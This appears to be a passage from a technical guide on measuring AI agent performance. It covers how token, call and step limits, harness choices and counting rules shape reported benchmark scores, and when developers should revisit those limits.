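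The last test needs the real model. The developer should also use the real model to measure the malformed-call rate over the whole set of test runs. Even if none of $n$ independent calls is malformed, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), or 1.5% for 200 calls. The developer should also compare the model's raw output with the harness's log. Xu and colleagues cite a case in which software between the model and the harness silently dropped well-formed calls, so the model seemed to have made none.

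A person or another model has to read the answers from the last test. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses several judge prompts, each for one narrow task. One checks whether a call's arguments were valid, its preconditions were met and its result was reported faithfully. Another looks for redundant calls. In logs where people had marked 281 errors, the narrow judges together found 95% of them, compared with at most 55% for a single general judge.

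### How to read a reported score

A published success rate describes how a model performs under particular limits. Xu and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model and settings on simulated office tasks. Of the 3,725 failed runs, 91.5% reached a limit on tokens, calls or turns, or had too few calls left to succeed. Only 5.5% ended in a wrong conclusion. These two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. The limits were deliberately tight, so limits may account for a smaller share of failures in other tests.

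In one part of the test, the agent had to follow a chain of records. It succeeded 85% of the time when the chain needed 14 calls and never when it needed 30. None of the 80 runs on the 30-call chains got past 23 calls. Of these, 69 used up their 128,000 tokens, and the harness stopped another nine early because too few of their 32 permitted calls remained to succeed. These failures therefore don't show that the models can't manage 30 dependent calls.

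Labels for failures can mislead in the same way. The grading program classed 849 failures as errors in choosing a tool, although the agent made no call in any of them. In 838 of those runs, the model reached the cap of 1,024 tokens per output before it could write a call. In the six combinations that hit this cap most often, increasing the visible tools from 8 to 128 lowered success by 43.7 points. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, the same increase lowered success by 2.7 points.

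A report should therefore state every limit, what counts towards it, what the model was told about it and how many runs reached it. *PowerBench* (2026), a test about power systems, is a good example of stating limits and counting rules. It allows 50 tool calls per question, one at a time, with 300 seconds and 1.5 megabytes of reading in total. It also states the maximum number of lines or rows per read and the time and output limits for Python, and it allows one retry for a badly formatted answer.

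Counting rules need the same care. In *SceneActBench* (2026), where agents build and edit 3D scenes, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5 in one harness and 34.6 in another with the same step limits. The paper warns that the same number of steps doesn't guarantee the same number of actions, since the harnesses package edits and image checks differently. It also estimated scores at step limits from 10 to 150, and the models' ranking changed as the limit rose.

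Usual limits vary even for the same well-known test. For SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) allows 500 steps, twice the 250 turns that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) takes as typical. For BrowseComp, *Agent-Editing World Model* allows 600 steps, while Liu and colleagues allowed 100 calls per tool. Scores from such different settings can't be used to rank the models.

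The rest of the harness also affects scores. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three similar models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, always with a limit of 50 steps. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by at most 5. Some changes in ranking depended on half a point, which is one run in 200, but the effect of the harness is much larger. They propose that every score come with a "Harness Card" listing the limits, tools, error messages, retry rules and other settings. Common rules are still at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST asked for comments on a first draft until March 2026.

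### Scores at several allowances

A score at one limit doesn't show whether the agent would have done better with a higher one. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured success over a wide range of token limits. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five times on each task, with and without feedback on whether an answer was correct. The gains below are averages over the models and both conditions.

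| Test | Typical allowance (tokens) | Extended allowance (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

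The typical allowance was enough for SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but too small to show what the models could do on the first two tests. The size of those two gains is uncertain. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks in this study, so each task is worth more than eight points, and the gains differed greatly between models. The rules were also generous, since a run could submit up to 999 answers and counted as a success if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it didn't. A product that gives its user one answer would gain less.

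AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that if the success rate is still rising at the highest limit tested, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A fixed limit also cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The right limit to test an agent under depends on the decision the score will inform. A company that will limit its agent to 20 searches needs the score at 20. Someone assessing whether a model could do something dangerous needs the score at a much higher limit, because another user may not apply the company's limit. If an agent runs out of calls and fails, the failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

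### When to revise the limits

Switching to a new model can raise or lower the right limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks when they had large allowances, and on four of six tests they also used fewer tokens on the tasks they solved. Models also differ in how often their calls fail. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, 0.7% of DeepSeek V4-Flash's calls failed, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5 Nano's. An agent that needs $n$ working calls, and whose calls fail at a rate $f$, makes about $n/(1-f)$ calls in total. For 18 working searches, that is about 18 calls with DeepSeek V4-Flash and 20 with GPT-5 Nano, and 20 would use the shop's whole limit if failed calls count toward it.

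A change to the tools, the call format, the prompt, the prices or the mix of customers' questions is a reason to check the limits again. If the shop replaces a search that returns short excerpts with one that returns full pages, the agent may need half as many searches but far more tokens for each. An agent that moves from JSON calls to scripts may make 100 nested calls where it used to make five direct ones, so the developer should repeat the boundary tests as well as the measurements after changing the format.

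Between such changes, the developer can watch the share of runs that reach the limit. In the example, a limit of 20 should cut off about 14% of runs. If the share climbs to 30%, the questions may have become harder, or a tool may have broken. The log from normal operation can't show whether a higher limit would help, because it contains no run with more than 20 searches. To find out, the developer has to repeat the test with the generous limit in the safe copy, using recent questions.
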